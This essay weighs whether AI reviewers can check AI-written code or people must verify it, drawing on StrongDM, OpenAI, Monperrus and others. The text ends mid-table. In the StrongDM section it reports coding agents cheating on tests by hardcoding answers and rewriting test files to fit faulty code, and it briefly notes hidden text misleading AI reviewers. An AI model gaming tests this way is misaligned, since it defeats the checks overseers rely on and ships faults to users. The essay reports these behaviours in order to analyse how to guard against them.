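# Using AI to check and improve AI-written software, and what human operators are for

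## How software is checked and what coding agents changed

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it is added. Automated tests run the program and compare its output with an expected answer. Together, these are the main way software teams catch errors before their users do. For most of the history of software, people both wrote and reviewed the code.

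Much new code now comes from coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until a programming task is done. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* puts AI's share of committed code at 65%, and 76% of the developers surveyed cannot verify that code fast enough. Sonar sells code-checking tools, and a survey can measure either figure only roughly, but the direction is clear. AI reviewers now do some of the code review too. These are models or agents that inspect a change and report faults, suggest fixes or approve it.

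### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop charges €5 for delivery, and its owner asks for free delivery on orders of €50 or more. The owner's request is the specification, a statement of what the software should do that someone can check it against. A programmer opens the file that works out delivery charges and adds a line that waives the charge when the total is *greater than* 50. A proposed set of edits like this is called a change, a diff or, on the code-hosting site GitHub, a pull request.

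The new line contains a fault, an error in code that makes the program behave wrongly. An order of exactly €50 should ship free, but it doesn't. The programmer also tidied the tax calculation in the same file, and orders to Norway, which were taxed correctly yesterday, are now not taxed at all. This second fault is a regression, a fault that an edit introduces into code that worked before.

Next, a server runs the shop's automated tests. The tests for a €30 order and an €80 order both pass, but nobody wrote a test for a €50 order or for Norway. A test suite is one example of an oracle, which is any source of the correct output. An oracle can only check the cases it has answers for. The old version of the shop's program is another oracle. Running last month's orders through both versions would expose the missing Norwegian tax, but it wouldn't show whether free delivery is correct, because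 the old version didn't offer it.

A colleague then reviews the change. Suppose it contains two more faults, making four in all. It crashes on gift cards, which have no delivery address, and the basket page still shows a €5 charge. The colleague files five reports, of which three describe real faults and two are false alarms. The reviewer's recall, the share of the real faults found, is three out of four, or 75%. The precision, the share of the reports that describe real faults, is three out of five, or 60%. It is easy to raise one by letting the other fall. For example, a reviewer who flags every line has perfect recall, but the reports are useless. Recall is also much harder to measure outside an experiment, because no one knows which faults everybody missed.

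*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) described how code review works at Google, using the logs of about 9 million changes. The author looks over the diff and the results of automatic analysers, then sends the change to a reviewer. The reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises or replies, and the reviewer marks the change "LGTM" (looks good to me). A failed automatic check blocks the change unless the developer explicitly overrides it. After approval, the author merges the change into the main code. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish.

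Merged code can still be wrong, and release engineers plan for that. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, wrote that Google "now assumes that every new release may contain one or more bugs". The usual precaution is a staged release. The new version (the "canary") serves a small part of the traffic while the old version serves the rest, and engineers monitor both. In the worked example in Google's *Canarying Releases*, a bad version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. If the canary does clearly worse than the old version, the engineers roll back by sending all traffic to the old version again.

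Google recommends monitoring error codes and response times for a simple web service. That would catch the gift-card crash if the reviewer missed it. It would not catch the €50 fault, because the site responds promptly and reports no error while charging €5 too much. To find that fault, someone has to compare the program with what the owner asked for, or wait for a customer to complain. Much of the disagreement about AI review concerns faults like this, where the program runs normally but does the wrong thing.

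### Where review came from and what it is for

Software review began as a meeting. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a procedure from IBM for a team of about four: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, plus the designer, the coder and a tester. Each member first studied the material alone. The team then met for no more than two hours at a time, while a reader took them through the logic piece by piece, at roughly 150 lines an hour for operating-system code. The moderator wrote down each error and kept the team from trying to solve it during the meeting. Afterwards the coder fixed the errors and the moderator checked that none remained open. Fagan counted any departure from the specification as an error, and justified the expense of inspections by arguing that an error found late could cost 10 to 100 times as much to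 fix.

The procedure was thorough and slow, and most teams eventually settled on something lighter. Sadowski and colleagues recount that until the late 2000s, most large open-source projects reviewed edits by sending them to mailing lists. GitHub introduced pull requests in February 2008, in a post titled *Oh yeah, there's pull requests now*. According to Cipriani's *The pull request* (2024), the first version only let a programmer who had copied a project click a button to send someone a message with a link to the copy. Cipriani argues that the resulting way of working emerged without anyone designing it. GitHub's *Pull Requests 2.0* later announced a redesign that gave every pull request a permanent address and tied it to the project's list of issues. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes today's pull request as a proposal to merge one branch of the code into another, with a discussion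 attached to particular lines.

Finding defects is only one purpose of code review. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft in 2012. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of them, and 39% chose code improvement, which covers readability, consistency and the team's conventions. Smaller groups chose sharing knowledge between colleagues (8%) or keeping the team aware of what is changing (9%). But of 570 review comments that the researchers sorted by hand, only 14% concerned defects, while 29% proposed improvements to working code.

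Finding bugs was even less of a motive at Google. One of its first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review chiefly to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Expectations of review also depend on who is reviewing whom. Reid's *Modern code review*, a set of notes on the Google study, lists education and maintaining norms for new team members, and gatekeeping between teams.

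These other goals matter for the argument about AI because a machine could find every fault without meeting them. A team whose members no longer read one another's changes may lose track of how its own program works. Finding faults also depends on understanding the program. The reviewers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said their main difficulty was understanding the change and the reason for it. The programmers in the survey rated finding defects as the goal that required the most understanding. Reviewers who already knew the files gave deeper comments and found subtler faults.

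### How agents write and review

A language model on its own turns text into more text. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus defines a coding agent as a language model in a loop with tools. An ordinary program sends the model the task and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with either a finished answer or a request, such as "open this file" or "run the tests". The program carries out the request, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. For the shop, an agent might search for the word "delivery", open the file, edit a line, run the tests, read a failure message and edit again. The loop stops when the model returns a finished answer or reaches a limit on time or money.

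The tools show the model the actual state of the software, so an agent can discover that its first attempt doesn't run and fix it. But the loop corrects only the errors that its feedback reveals. An agent working with the shop's two tests, at €30 and €80, could write "greater than 50", see both tests pass and stop, as the programmer did.

An AI reviewer is often a coding agent that has been told to review code instead of writing it. It reads the diff, may open other files or run scripts to check a suspected problem, and then comments on particular lines or gives a verdict. Simpler reviewers call the model once and post its reply. Some products only review code. The best known is CodeRabbit, which labels its comments as potential issues, refactoring suggestions or nitpicks. Others, including GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, both write and review code.

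The engineer Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents upset this unplanned balance because they produce a thousand lines in moments, while people read no faster than before. Osmani's response is partly to use more AI, with agents sorting the queue of incoming pull requests on his open-source projects.

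Records from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests for other firms, show signs of the queue. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that across 28 million runs, activity rose 59%, while the median team's throughput on the main branch fell 7% and the share of successful builds dropped to 70.8%, a five-year low. Those figures don't separate slow review from broken code, either of which would hold changes back.

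### How common AI-on-AI review is

In the largest count, which covers public code, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*) searched records of GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for signatures that AI products leave, such as a standard line in a pull request's text or an account name that only the vendor controls. They identified 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. Of the reviewed pull requests, 208,145 were reviewed by the same product that wrote them and 45,269 by a different product, including 4,773 that were reviewed by both.

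Almost all of these reviews are recent. In the first quarter of 2025, the researchers found 57 pull requests with a review from a different product than the one that wrote them, and 40 with a review from the same product. By the third quarter, the numbers were 25,492 and 57,080. The rate of self-review varies widely between products. Among Copilot's pull requests that had an AI review, 95.7% had one from Copilot itself. The equivalent figure for Anthropic's Claude Code was 0.5%. A review from a different product may not be independent, because different products can run on the same underlying model.

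The median wait for a first AI review was 1.2 minutes across products and 4.7 minutes within one product, counting only records with usable timestamps. At Google a decade earlier, the median wait for a person's first comments on a small change was a little under an hour, which was fast for the industry.

The counts are lower bounds because the data omit agents that leave no signature, and a signature can be lost when a maintainer squashes several edits into one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also excluded 1.73 million candidate pull requests, 38% of their initial pool, nearly all because the only evidence of an agent was the branch name, which any user can choose. The data also omit private repositories. The 8.8% describes only the pull requests that the researchers could attribute. The true share could be higher or lower, because lost signatures reduce both the number of reviewed pull requests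 and the total.

The figures cover only reviews that the researchers could attribute to AI, so a person may also have read and approved any of these pull requests.

A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that people usually still review AI-written code. Kerner (2026) reported the results in November in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it is merged. Most organisations that use agents to review their own code therefore do so in addition to human review.

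The value of the human reading is less clear. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When they review, 58% grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, which would let the €50 fault in the shop's code through. For 45%, code review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, and its product is meant to relieve a shortage of reviewers, so the 45% figure in particular deserves some caution. The answers about poor understanding less obviously serve anyone's interests.

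### The question

A human operator is the person who directs, checks, approves or answers for what coding agents produce. The work that remains for the operator after an agent has written a change depends on whether further AI checks can make the change reliable enough to release or a person has to verify it.

Monperrus argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review more cheaply than colleagues can, and that people who must approve everything agents write will end up approving it without real scrutiny. On this view, independent agents should check routine changes, and people should keep reviewing high-risk changes, new architecture, and code that a named person must legally answer for.

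The opposing view is that language models are good at drafting, summarising and finding bugs, but people must still verify the finished work. GitHub, which itself sells coding agents, makes a similar argument in *The executive's guide*. It says that tests are necessary but not sufficient, and that human experience and oversight remain "bedrock".

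## The case for having AI check AI

The fullest argument for letting AI check AI comes from Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He claims that agents can meet every goal of review and that people will end up approving agents' code without properly checking it. He concludes that, for routine changes, the drawbacks of compulsory human review already outweigh its benefits. By the time he published, a few teams had already stopped reading their agents' code, and their methods show in practice much of what he describes only in the abstract.

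### Why human review might not be worth requiring

Monperrus compares agents with human review in practice. Most review comments at Microsoft didn't concern defects, and he reads the research as showing that people catch surface problems well but deep errors of logic unreliably. A human reviewer typically reads the diff, while an agent can also read the whole file, the test suite, the documentation and the history of every function the change touches, and repair any faults it finds. In the shop example, an agent could search the whole program for places that display a delivery charge and find the basket page that still shows €5, which a reviewer reading only the diff would have no reason to open.

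Monperrus argues that agents can also meet the other goals of review. Automatic formatters already handle layout, and agents can extend this to naming and the proper use of libraries. On security, an agent can check every change against a list of known kinds of vulnerability, which a busy developer rarely does. To spread knowledge, agents can write explanations and update the documentation whenever a change is merged. This last argument is the least convincing, since an explanation helps only if somebody reads it. He expects teams to lose some informal conversation and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring. He also says agents can keep developers aware of what their colleagues are doing, but gives no separate argument for this.

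His second claim is that human approval of agent-written code is a dead end, first because it gives little assurance. A model can write hundreds of lines that look consistent but contain a subtle error that shows up only when someone runs the code or traces the data through it. A person who reads the diff sees plausible code and passing tests, and approves. The second reason is that people can't keep up. Suppose a team can review 20 changes a day properly and its agents open 30. Either the backlog grows by ten a day or each change gets a third less attention, and faster agents make both outcomes worse. Companies now sell products on this premise. When Anthropic launched a set of reviewing agents in November, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) described the queue of pull requests as the new constraint on software teams.

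The third claim is that a human reviewer adds less once agents have already reviewed the change. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults, agents catch 90 of them, and a person would catch half of any batch. That person would find 50 faults working alone, but only five when working after the agents, for the same hours of reading. Monperrus argues that the number of faults left for people to find shrinks as agents improve, while the cost of human review stays the same, and that for routine changes this cost already exceeds the benefit.

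The argument is broadly sound, but he gives figures only for the time review takes. He cites developers who spend 10–15% of their working hours on review and waits that often exceed a day, although the median review at Google took under four hours. He doesn't estimate how many faults people would still catch after the agents had finished. If people and agents notice different kinds of faults, that number could be much larger than five.

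Monperrus synthesizes other people's results and reports no new experiment, and much of his evidence is old or indirect. His main evidence of capability is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real reported problems in Python projects. Scores rose from 1.7% for an early GPT-4 system to over 70% by late 2025, but the benchmark measures repairing code, not judging someone else's change. For code review, he relies on CodeReviewer, a model from 2022, and an evaluation from 2023, both of which predate today's agents. Because models have improved so much since then, the age of this evidence probably makes his case look weaker than it is, but it also means he cites no comparison of current agents with current reviewers. In a longer version of the paper, Monperrus concedes that without such a comparison, claims in either direction rest on "proxy evidence". He proposes that teams track agents'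 recall on planted or confirmed faults, the share of reported faults that agents fix unaided, and the share of faults that reach users despite an agent's approval.

### Objections, and what stays with people

Unlike a human colleague, who will usually admit to being unsure, a model may approve a faulty change without comment. Monperrus would train AI reviewers to abstain when they don't know. He would also have several agents with different models and instructions review each change, and merge it only when all of them agree. Three reviewers that each miss a fifth of the faults would together miss under 1% if their errors were independent, but still a fifth if they all missed the same ones. He accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of weakness it tends to write, and recommends using specialised security models to look for them. Text hidden in code can also mislead an AI reviewer, and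 he knows of no complete defence.

Another objection is that only people can judge whether a change fits a system's long-term design. Monperrus replies that reviewers of single changes seldom do this anyway, and that design documents and dedicated architecture reviews are better places for it. He treats ethics similarly, leaving the people who set the requirements and those who monitor the product after release to judge whether a new feature invades users' privacy.

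On accountability, Monperrus points out in the longer version that build servers and security scanners already block releases, even though no named person is behind each verdict. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a scanner that blocks a release leaves the decision to ship with somebody, whereas an agent that approves a change makes that decision. He acknowledges that lawyers and engineers still have to work out who is liable when an agent approves something harmful.

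Monperrus leaves to people high-risk changes, new architecture, legally regulated code, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The last category could be large. An agent can compare the code with the request if the shop's owner wrote down "€50 or more", but no number of agents will find the fault if the owner only mentioned it in a meeting. Monperrus expects developers to spend more of their time writing requirements precisely enough for agents to act on.

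### How StrongDM tests code that nobody reads

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to companies' systems, went further than Monperrus proposes. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy and two colleagues set up an AI team that would write no code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) made it a rule that people must neither write nor review code. He also wrote that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, has room for improvement. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) remarked that a team building security software had come to treat human review as an obstacle.

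The programmer Simon Willison visited StrongDM's AI team in October 2025 as one of a few invited guests. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) asked how unreviewed code could possibly be sensible when language models make such strange mistakes, and how anyone can prove that software works if agents write both the program and its tests.

The team had met this problem early. According to McCarthy, the agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agents began to cheat. A function that should decide whether an order ships free can pass a test with an €80 order by returning "yes" for every order. An agent that can edit the test files can also rewrite a test to match its faulty code.

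StrongDM responded by replacing most tests with what it calls scenarios. A scenario describes something a user wants to do, from beginning to end, such as "a customer with €50 of goods checks out and pays no delivery charge". The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents writing the program can't see them. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back some data to check whether a model has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples. Willison compared StrongDM's approach to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well.

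This protection is incomplete because agents revise the program until it does well on the hidden scenarios, and the results of each round reveal something about them. With each round, the program can fit those particular scenarios more closely. A team would need to keep adding new scenarios to know how the program handles new cases.

A language model then judges the results. Much of the software StrongDM builds contains AI agents, so the same scenario can turn out differently on different runs, and a pass or fail doesn't describe it well. McCarthy defines "satisfaction" as the fraction of all observed runs, across all scenarios, that would likely satisfy the user. With 200 scenarios and five runs of each, 970 satisfactory runs out of 1,000 would give a score of 97%. This average can hide a consistent fault. If the €50 order fails on all five of its runs, the score drops by only half a percentage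 point. The score is also an estimate, because the model has to judge what a user would think.

StrongDM's software manages permissions across outside services such as Slack and the login service Okta. These services limit how many requests a customer can send. To run its scenarios without those limits, the team had agents build working copies of six services: Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. McCarthy says the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

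As Willison understood the method, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it build an imitation. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, said the team also aimed for full compatibility with the popular software libraries that programmers use to connect to each service. A library written for the real Slack should work unchanged with the copy. This is a good check, but it covers only the behaviour those libraries use. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage copied, one commenter objected that a wrong copy makes the test results wrong too. Another argued that someone who knows the system must still check that the finished program matches what its owners intended.

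With all this in place, the team ignores the code itself and infers whether it is correct only from how the program behaves. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a neural network, the millions of numbers that nobody reads one by one. The team released its coding agent, Attractor, as three text files of specifications with no code, for others to give to their own agents. A participant in the Hacker News thread *Building Attractor* estimated their length at 6,000 to 7,000 lines and used them to produce a working agent.

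### Whether correctness compounds

The factory depends on agents improving a program over long runs. McCarthy writes that before late 2024, agents left to work on a program accumulated misunderstandings, made-up details and duplicate code until the product collapsed. He says long runs began to "compound correctness rather than error" with the October 2024 revision of Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

Conffab's *StrongDM Software Factory* (2026) reproduces a diagram that illustrates this with a rising line labelled 1.01 and a falling line labelled 0.99. If each step multiplies a program's quality by 1.01, after 100 steps the quality is about 2.7 times what it was. At 0.99 per step, it falls to about 0.37 times what it was. A small difference in the average step therefore decides whether letting an agent keep working helps or hurts. If the average multiplier has risen from below 1 to above 1, a person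 who stops the agents every hour to read the code is slowing down a process that improves on its own.

The 1% is an illustration, and StrongDM has not published a measured rate. The date of McCarthy's turning point is also uncertain, since Willison reports that many developers saw agents become reliable only a year later, in November 2025. Models have improved much since either date, so a claim that was premature in 2024 could be true now. But the feedback only pushes the program towards what the scenarios measure. A fault that no scenario exposes stays in the program, and later work builds on it.

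StrongDM's account gives no counts of defects, outages or security incidents, and none seem to have been published since. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* notes that only a few companies have written publicly about working this way. Willison said in the Hacker News discussion that StrongDM's AI lab used the method, but that the company did not yet build its core product that way.

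There is a little public evidence in CXDB, a storage system of about 32,000 lines that the team released. A programmer who spent a few minutes with it reported in *Building Attractor* that the code silently ignored many errors, determined its next step by searching the text of its own error messages, and contained an unnamed function 800 lines long. The programmer thought several passages were probably bugs but wasn't sure of any. Someone from the team replied that human expertise "can currently beat the models in general", that the gap was shrinking, and that agents would be set to work on the problems. One quick reading can't settle how well the software runs, but it shows that in February 2026 a knowledgeable reader could still find problems that the factory's own checks had let through.

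Willison also wrote that the method interested him far less if it cost $20,000 a month per engineer, which is $1,000 a day for 20 working days. He got by on a $200 monthly subscription, but he wasn't running many simulated testers day and night. StrongDM did not say in its account whether a cheaper version would work as well.

### A million lines without a required reader

OpenAI published a similar experiment five days after StrongDM. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers began work in late August 2025, and the team later grew to seven. After five months, the codebase had about a million lines, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. The team estimated that writing the code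 by hand would have taken ten times as long.

An engineer describes a task and starts an agent. The agent writes the change, reviews it, asks other agents for reviews and revises until all the reviewers approve. It often merges the change itself. People may read pull requests but don't have to. The "harness" of the title is the set of tools, documents and automatic checks that the engineers built around the model to make this work.

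Human testing soon became the bottleneck, so the engineers gave the agents ways to test the product themselves. An agent can start its own copy of the application, click through it in a browser and read its logs and performance figures. Given a bug report, it can reproduce the bug, record a video of the failure, fix the bug and record a second video of the working version. Automated checks also enforce rules about the code's structure, such as which parts may depend on which others. When an agent breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for fixing the problem.

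Agents also copied whatever patterns they found in the codebase, including bad ones. For a time the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down their preferences as rules and had agents look for violations on a regular schedule. Most of the resulting clean-up changes take a person less than a minute to review.

Lopopolo defends merging with few required checks because agents can correct mistakes with little effort, while waiting holds up work. He says this would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code. The reasoning fits an internal product better than a bank's payment system, where a mistake can do harm before anyone corrects it. The engineers still choose the work, turn users' comments into criteria for success and check the results. Lopopolo doesn't expect the method to work on other projects without similar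 investment, and he doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over years. OpenAI sells Codex, and his account includes no fault rates.

### Individuals who stopped reading

In *Software 2.0*, Aaron Stannard describes a parser whose code he rarely reads, even though it affects security decisions. The parser breaks typed computer commands into their parts. Netclaw, an AI assistant with thousands of active installations, uses it to decide which commands to run without asking the user. If the parser gets a command wrong, Netclaw could run something the user never approved.

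He relies on three conditions. First, the parser has a narrow job. It describes a command's structure, doesn't assess whether the command is safe, and reports failure when a command is too complex to analyse. Second, checking the parser is quick, because he has thousands of example commands with expected results and can run them all in under a minute. Third, he owns Netclaw, so he learns of mistakes quickly and adds each one to the examples. He admits to regressions, and says that most projects don't meet these conditions and that people should read most AI-written code.

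Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, is less selective. He made "I will not read a line of this code" a fixed constraint and designed his checks around it. Automatic rules block the failures he has learned to expect from agents, such as duplicated code and tests that check nothing. Several models then review each change with different information: one gets only the diff, another the whole codebase, and a third only the specification. Martin writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program as a user would, because all the models can reach the same wrong conclusion when the specification is wrong. He accepts that code that passes these checks may still have problems he doesn't know about.

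Neither of them gives failure rates. The nearest thing to outcome data comes from Twill, a hiring marketplace with a two-person software factory, introduced in Cate's *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (2026). *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) reports that monthly merged pull requests rose from 31 in April to 931 in November. The pair rely on many layers of automatic checks, which cost more to run than the AI does.

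Cate also counts hotfixes, which are urgent repairs to the live product. August had eight, seven of them for defects. October had four, two of them for defects. November also had four, one for a defect and three for urgent business changes. One urgent defect in a month with 931 merged changes is a good result, especially after a large increase in output. But the count includes only faults that somebody noticed and thought urgent, so a shop that overcharged its €50 customers could go months without a hotfix.

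## The case for having people verify the finished work

Most people who want a human to verify finished code also use AI to write and inspect it. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits praises language models for writing boilerplate, summarising code and finding bugs. The engineer also tells developers to treat a model's output like the work of a junior colleague who has never seen the project, reviewing it thoroughly and never merging it without testing.

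In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport describes a senior engineer in Silicon Valley who handed all his programming to Claude Code. AI-written features then crashed his company's product twice, and his boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. He now writes most code by hand and uses AI only for narrow tasks such as tests and throwaway scripts. This is one person's experience, and some of Newport's readers replied that their AI-written software, mostly new projects, had run without unusual trouble.

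### Drafts are cheap to throw away

The engineer trusts AI with a throwaway script but not with the product because mistakes in the product can do much more harm. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly reports that the shop's program crashes on gift cards. A developer tries a gift card, sees it work and dismisses the report within minutes. A bad draft also does little harm, because someone was going to work on it anyway. But once the program is finished, nobody is looking for its mistakes, and a €5 overcharge continues until a customer complains.

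How people use an output matters more than what kind of output it is. An AI reviewer's comments are suggestions if a developer goes through them. But if the team merges every change that receives no comments, the AI's review is the final decision, and any fault it missed goes straight to customers. A wrong summary does little harm to someone who is about to read the code, but it can badly mislead someone who reads only the summary.

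*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at fixing them, and worst at establishing which of its own findings are real. It cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used file-transfer tool. In February he said the project had fixed more than a hundred issues that AI tools found, but that the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

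The best reply is that finished work can be easy to discard too. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI merges with few required checks because its agents can quickly correct a mistake, and a staged release lets engineers withdraw a bad version. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) gives this some support. Half of the fixes that followed merged agent changes within 30 days came in the first week, and the agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes. Releasing a mistake therefore does little harm in an internal tool whose users complain promptly. It does much more when nobody would notice the fault, or when the harm is permanent, as with leaked customer data.

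### Faults that look like correct code

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026), the software researcher Spinellis argued that people need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it. Programmers have to understand unfamiliar code before they can get far in changing it by hand, a requirement Spinellis calls a control gate. An agent's change already passes its tests when the reviewer gets it, so nothing forces the reviewer to understand it or reveals that they don't. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Spinellis cites research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as a can opener.

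He adds that faults in AI-written code are harder to see. A colleague who thinks differently can often spot a programmer's slip or misunderstanding, but a language model generates whatever text is most likely to come next, so even its faulty code looks correct. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes these faults even easier to miss.

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools, and 19 mentioned subtle bugs in AI-written code that are hard to find by simple inspection. Eight of the 20 also thought that many AI faults resemble human ones. The researchers collected further examples from public bug fixes and developers' conversations with ChatGPT. Many of these were obvious, including 87 errors of syntax or type and 69 references to functions or attributes that don't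 exist, which automatic tools usually catch. The collection can't show how many subtle faults remain, because it contains only faults that somebody noticed.

Comparisons of merged code have the same limitation, and their results conflict. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes were slightly less likely than people's to introduce bugs. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that the odds of a later fix were 1.41 to 1.62 times as high for agents' changes.

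Automation bias may also be weaker than Spinellis fears. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a bias towards patches labelled as human. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1% of the practitioners surveyed said they require more evidence for AI-written changes.

Monperrus starts from the same premise, that faulty code looks correct, but concludes that a person who reads it provides little assurance. Spinellis advises people to "try to be even more vigilant", a weak remedy for a problem he attributes to the way people think. The programmer Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, is much more hostile to AI than Monperrus but agrees with him about human readers. Glyph writes that people can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time and miss bugs they aren't looking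 for, so automated tests and security scanners should catch them.

A case from Trail of Bits supports this reply more than it supports the firm's own advice. An engineer there had written Vendetect, a tool that finds code copied from one project to another. When it crashed for a user, Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted a rewrite. The engineer read the diagnosis and found it plausible, and the rewrite did stop the crash. But Vendetect now produced empty output, and its tests failed. Running the program and its tests exposed the bad fix when reading had not, even though the engineer had written the original function. A person still had to find the real cause, which was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalisation. The Mac's file system treats such names as the same.

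### A second model has to guess the intent too

Checking a program means comparing it with what someone wanted, which the code may not record. The Trail of Bits engineer gave three leading models a tiny C function that adds one to a whole number and asked them to translate it into Python. All three gave the obvious translation. But whole numbers in C have a maximum size, and the language doesn't define what happens beyond it, while Python's numbers keep growing. The right translation depends on what the original programmer expected at the limit. A second model that reads the same function has no more information about this than the first.

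Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that AI review is circular without a specification, because the reviewer can compare the code only with itself. He tested this by planting one bug in each of several small functions and asking models to review them without giving them the relevant rule. Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Five other bugs were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. Claude found three of these in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five, but it never found the fifth, a function that used the wrong method to estimate interest rates.

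Zietsman then tested four models on five more specialised bugs, running each model five times on each bug. The models found the planted bug in 57 of the 100 reviews. One function swapped the fuel reserves that international aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini detected the swap in every run. Claude approved the function every time and stated the swapped figures as the official rule. Another bug violated a medical coding rule about which codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and none of the models detected it in any run.

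The experiments are small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test his hypothesis. A larger test with newer models supports the same conclusion. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that the best AI reviewer caught 71.9% of known bugs in open-source projects. Reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on one company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project to find. The smaller share of bugs visible in the code change itself explained about a fifth of the drop.

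The other side can answer that human reviewers often have to guess too. One developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complained that with AI-generated code "you're reconstructing intent". A person can solve this by writing the intent down before any code exists. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships about 40 pull requests a day on his own and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans, 20 to 30 agents work from them in parallel, and an automated gate checks the results. Zietsman recommends specifications that a computer can run as tests, with AI review for structural problems that those tests can't cover, and doesn't call for more human reading either.

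The argument shows that people have to supply the intent, which is different from having to check the code. I find this reply strong, but it fails for requirements that nobody thought to write down. Tufano and colleagues traced 43 faults to incomplete requirements in the developer's prompt. Someone who tries out the shop may realise that free delivery shouldn't apply to a 40-kilogram parcel, although no specification mentions weight.

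### Models don't learn from a review

Glyph's main objection to reviewing a model's code is that the model may repeat a mistake the day after a reviewer points it out. A human colleague who hears the same comment a few times stops making the mistake, so the reviewer can gradually stop looking for it. Teams try to prevent repeated mistakes by adding instructions to a file that the agent reads before each task, but Glyph says this "just doesn't work", because models handle a growing amount of text badly.

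Sehgal and Panahandeh (2026) confirm the basic complaint in *Stratum*, writing that coding agents still start every session with no memory of past work, so they retry approaches that failed and forget causes they found hours earlier. The evidence on remedies is mixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested instruction files with four coding agents. The agents generally followed the instructions, but the files raised costs and made no statistically significant difference to how many tasks the agents completed. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) found that agents wrote correct code more often when a system stored their experience of earlier tasks in the same project, although they sometimes reused a memory without checking that it still applied. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes newer systems that also store solutions people have validated. Glyph's "probably never will" therefore looks too strong.

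A team can also learn on the model's behalf by turning each mistake into an automated test. Every later agent then has to pass that test, whereas a human colleague may forget the lesson or leave. Stannard uses this method with his parser, and Glyph recommends it too. It works well for mistakes that a test can detect.

Verifying the finished work does less to preserve what reviewers used to learn. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who says that some of the slowness of working with colleagues let them find out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. Osmani (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands.

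### What checking costs

If people must check AI's work, using AI pays only when prompting and checking take less time than doing the task by hand. Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, put this into a formula:

FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

The table defines each variable and shows two worked cases, with times in minutes. The first case uses Glyph's numbers, and the second changes only the checking time.

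| Variable | Meaning | Cheap checking | Costly checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Time a person takes to write one prompt | 5 | 5 |
| I | Time the model takes to respond | 1 | 1 |
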